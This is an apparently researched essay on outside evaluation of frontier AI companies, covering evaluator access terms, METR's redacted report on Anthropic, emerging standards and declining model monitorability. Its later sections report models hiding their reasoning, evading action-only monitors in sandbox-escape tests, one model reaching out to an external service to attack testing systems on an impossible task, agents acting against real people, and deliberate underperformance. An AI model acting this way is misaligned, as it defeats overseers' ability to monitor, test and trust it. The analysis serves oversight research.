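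OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees with safety concerns would therefore have reason to keep quiet.

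OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Under its arrangement with Transluce, the complete, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the managers who decide on redactions are not the only people who see what they removed. Any future code could copy this feature.

### What redaction did to METR's report

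On 5 November, METR published the first results from its work inside Anthropic, which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks there and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

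METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was rough. On one benchmark index the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

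Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI doubling the pace of research, so the company's decisions could depend on numbers that METR could not determine precisely. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

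Because METR had the right to publish without a veto, readers learned that an outsider with access to the private figures expressed less certainty than the public report did. But they could not check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, writing that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the cuts made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

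Anthropic has a fair argument against publishing the report, since a method for accelerating AI research would help careless rivals as well as careful ones. The argument is much weaker against showing the report to a committee in confidence. Byrne has to rely on persuasion, whereas a developer that refuses the EU's AI Office risks a fine, which is a practical advantage of a legal duty over even a generous voluntary arrangement.

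### Attempts at common rules

OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, but some evaluators have begun to write rules for outside assessment in general. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under at OpenAI. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If other evaluators do this, readers will be able to compare companies, and a company that refuses more than its rivals will face pressure to explain why.

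*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should go further and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, thinks this would let companies learn from one another's methods, allow scientists with no stake in the industry to join the debate, and help everyone tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. The November report fell well short of this, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

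AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. It says AISI is not trying to impose requirements. The British government told MPs that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

### Whether delay is deciding the outcome

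Some of this fits Sowa's account, in which people with urgent problems adopt something simpler while an official standard is late. METR published a report twelve weeks after its first day inside Anthropic. The European standards bodies took more than two years to put their first requested draft out for comment.

The European standards deal with uses such as recruitment and lending. No official standard for testing frontier models exists, so the methods that evaluators and companies are developing do not displace one. Those methods could become official later, as Fortran and C did, and AISI hopes for something like that.

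The danger is that practices favouring companies will become normal first. Evaluators benefit if every company offers the same terms, because they no longer have to negotiate with each one, and this creates some pressure towards common terms. But a company gains little from offering evaluators better terms than its rivals do. A committee writing down current practice would find that companies choose their evaluators, approve requests for access and decide what to redact, and it would need outside pressure to change any of these.

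Cotra raises a more basic objection to writing standards now, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. On that view, the delay in the standards is a smaller problem, because a committee that had finished on time would have had little reliable to put in them. The objection is strongest for loss of control. Tests for hacking ability are further along, and a standard could at least specify how companies report them.

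### Models that are harder to watch

Any code or practice that relies on testing assumes that testers can see what a model is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which they can. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on AISI's pre-release tests, that several of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening.

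Newer models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. It had warned in May that oversight might erode in this way, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of the changes had come faster than expected.

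Testers had told the models in the sandbox test to escape, so the result is evidence of ability, not inclination. Other AISI tests give some evidence of inclination. AISI reported that in one, staff had misconfigured a hacking exercise so that it was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI used a monitor to count such cheating and treats the totals as a minimum, because the monitor may miss cases.

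Weaker monitoring can make a model look safer than the one before. If N3 tries to leave its test environment once in every thousand runs, it makes ten attempts in 10,000 runs, and a monitor that detects nine in ten would report nine. If Northmoor's next model tries just as often but its attempts are harder to detect, the same monitor might catch only half and report five. Northmoor could then announce a fall of 44 per cent, and an Illinois auditor could confirm that it had run the test and recorded the result correctly.

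The EU Code would handle this a little better, because it requires companies to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Its safety margin would help less, because Northmoor based its margin on the gap between its own testers' scores and those of outsiders, which is no use if N3 hides the same ability from both. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods cannot help until researchers find better ones. Company frameworks and system cards are easier to revise, but they are also limited by the lack of better methods.

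Some precautions depend less on interpreting the model. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026, after AI agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. It resumed most of its testing by October, after tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Of these changes, the control on internet access relies least on interpreting the model correctly. But AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, so the more tightly it restricts them, the less the test can reveal about a real attack.
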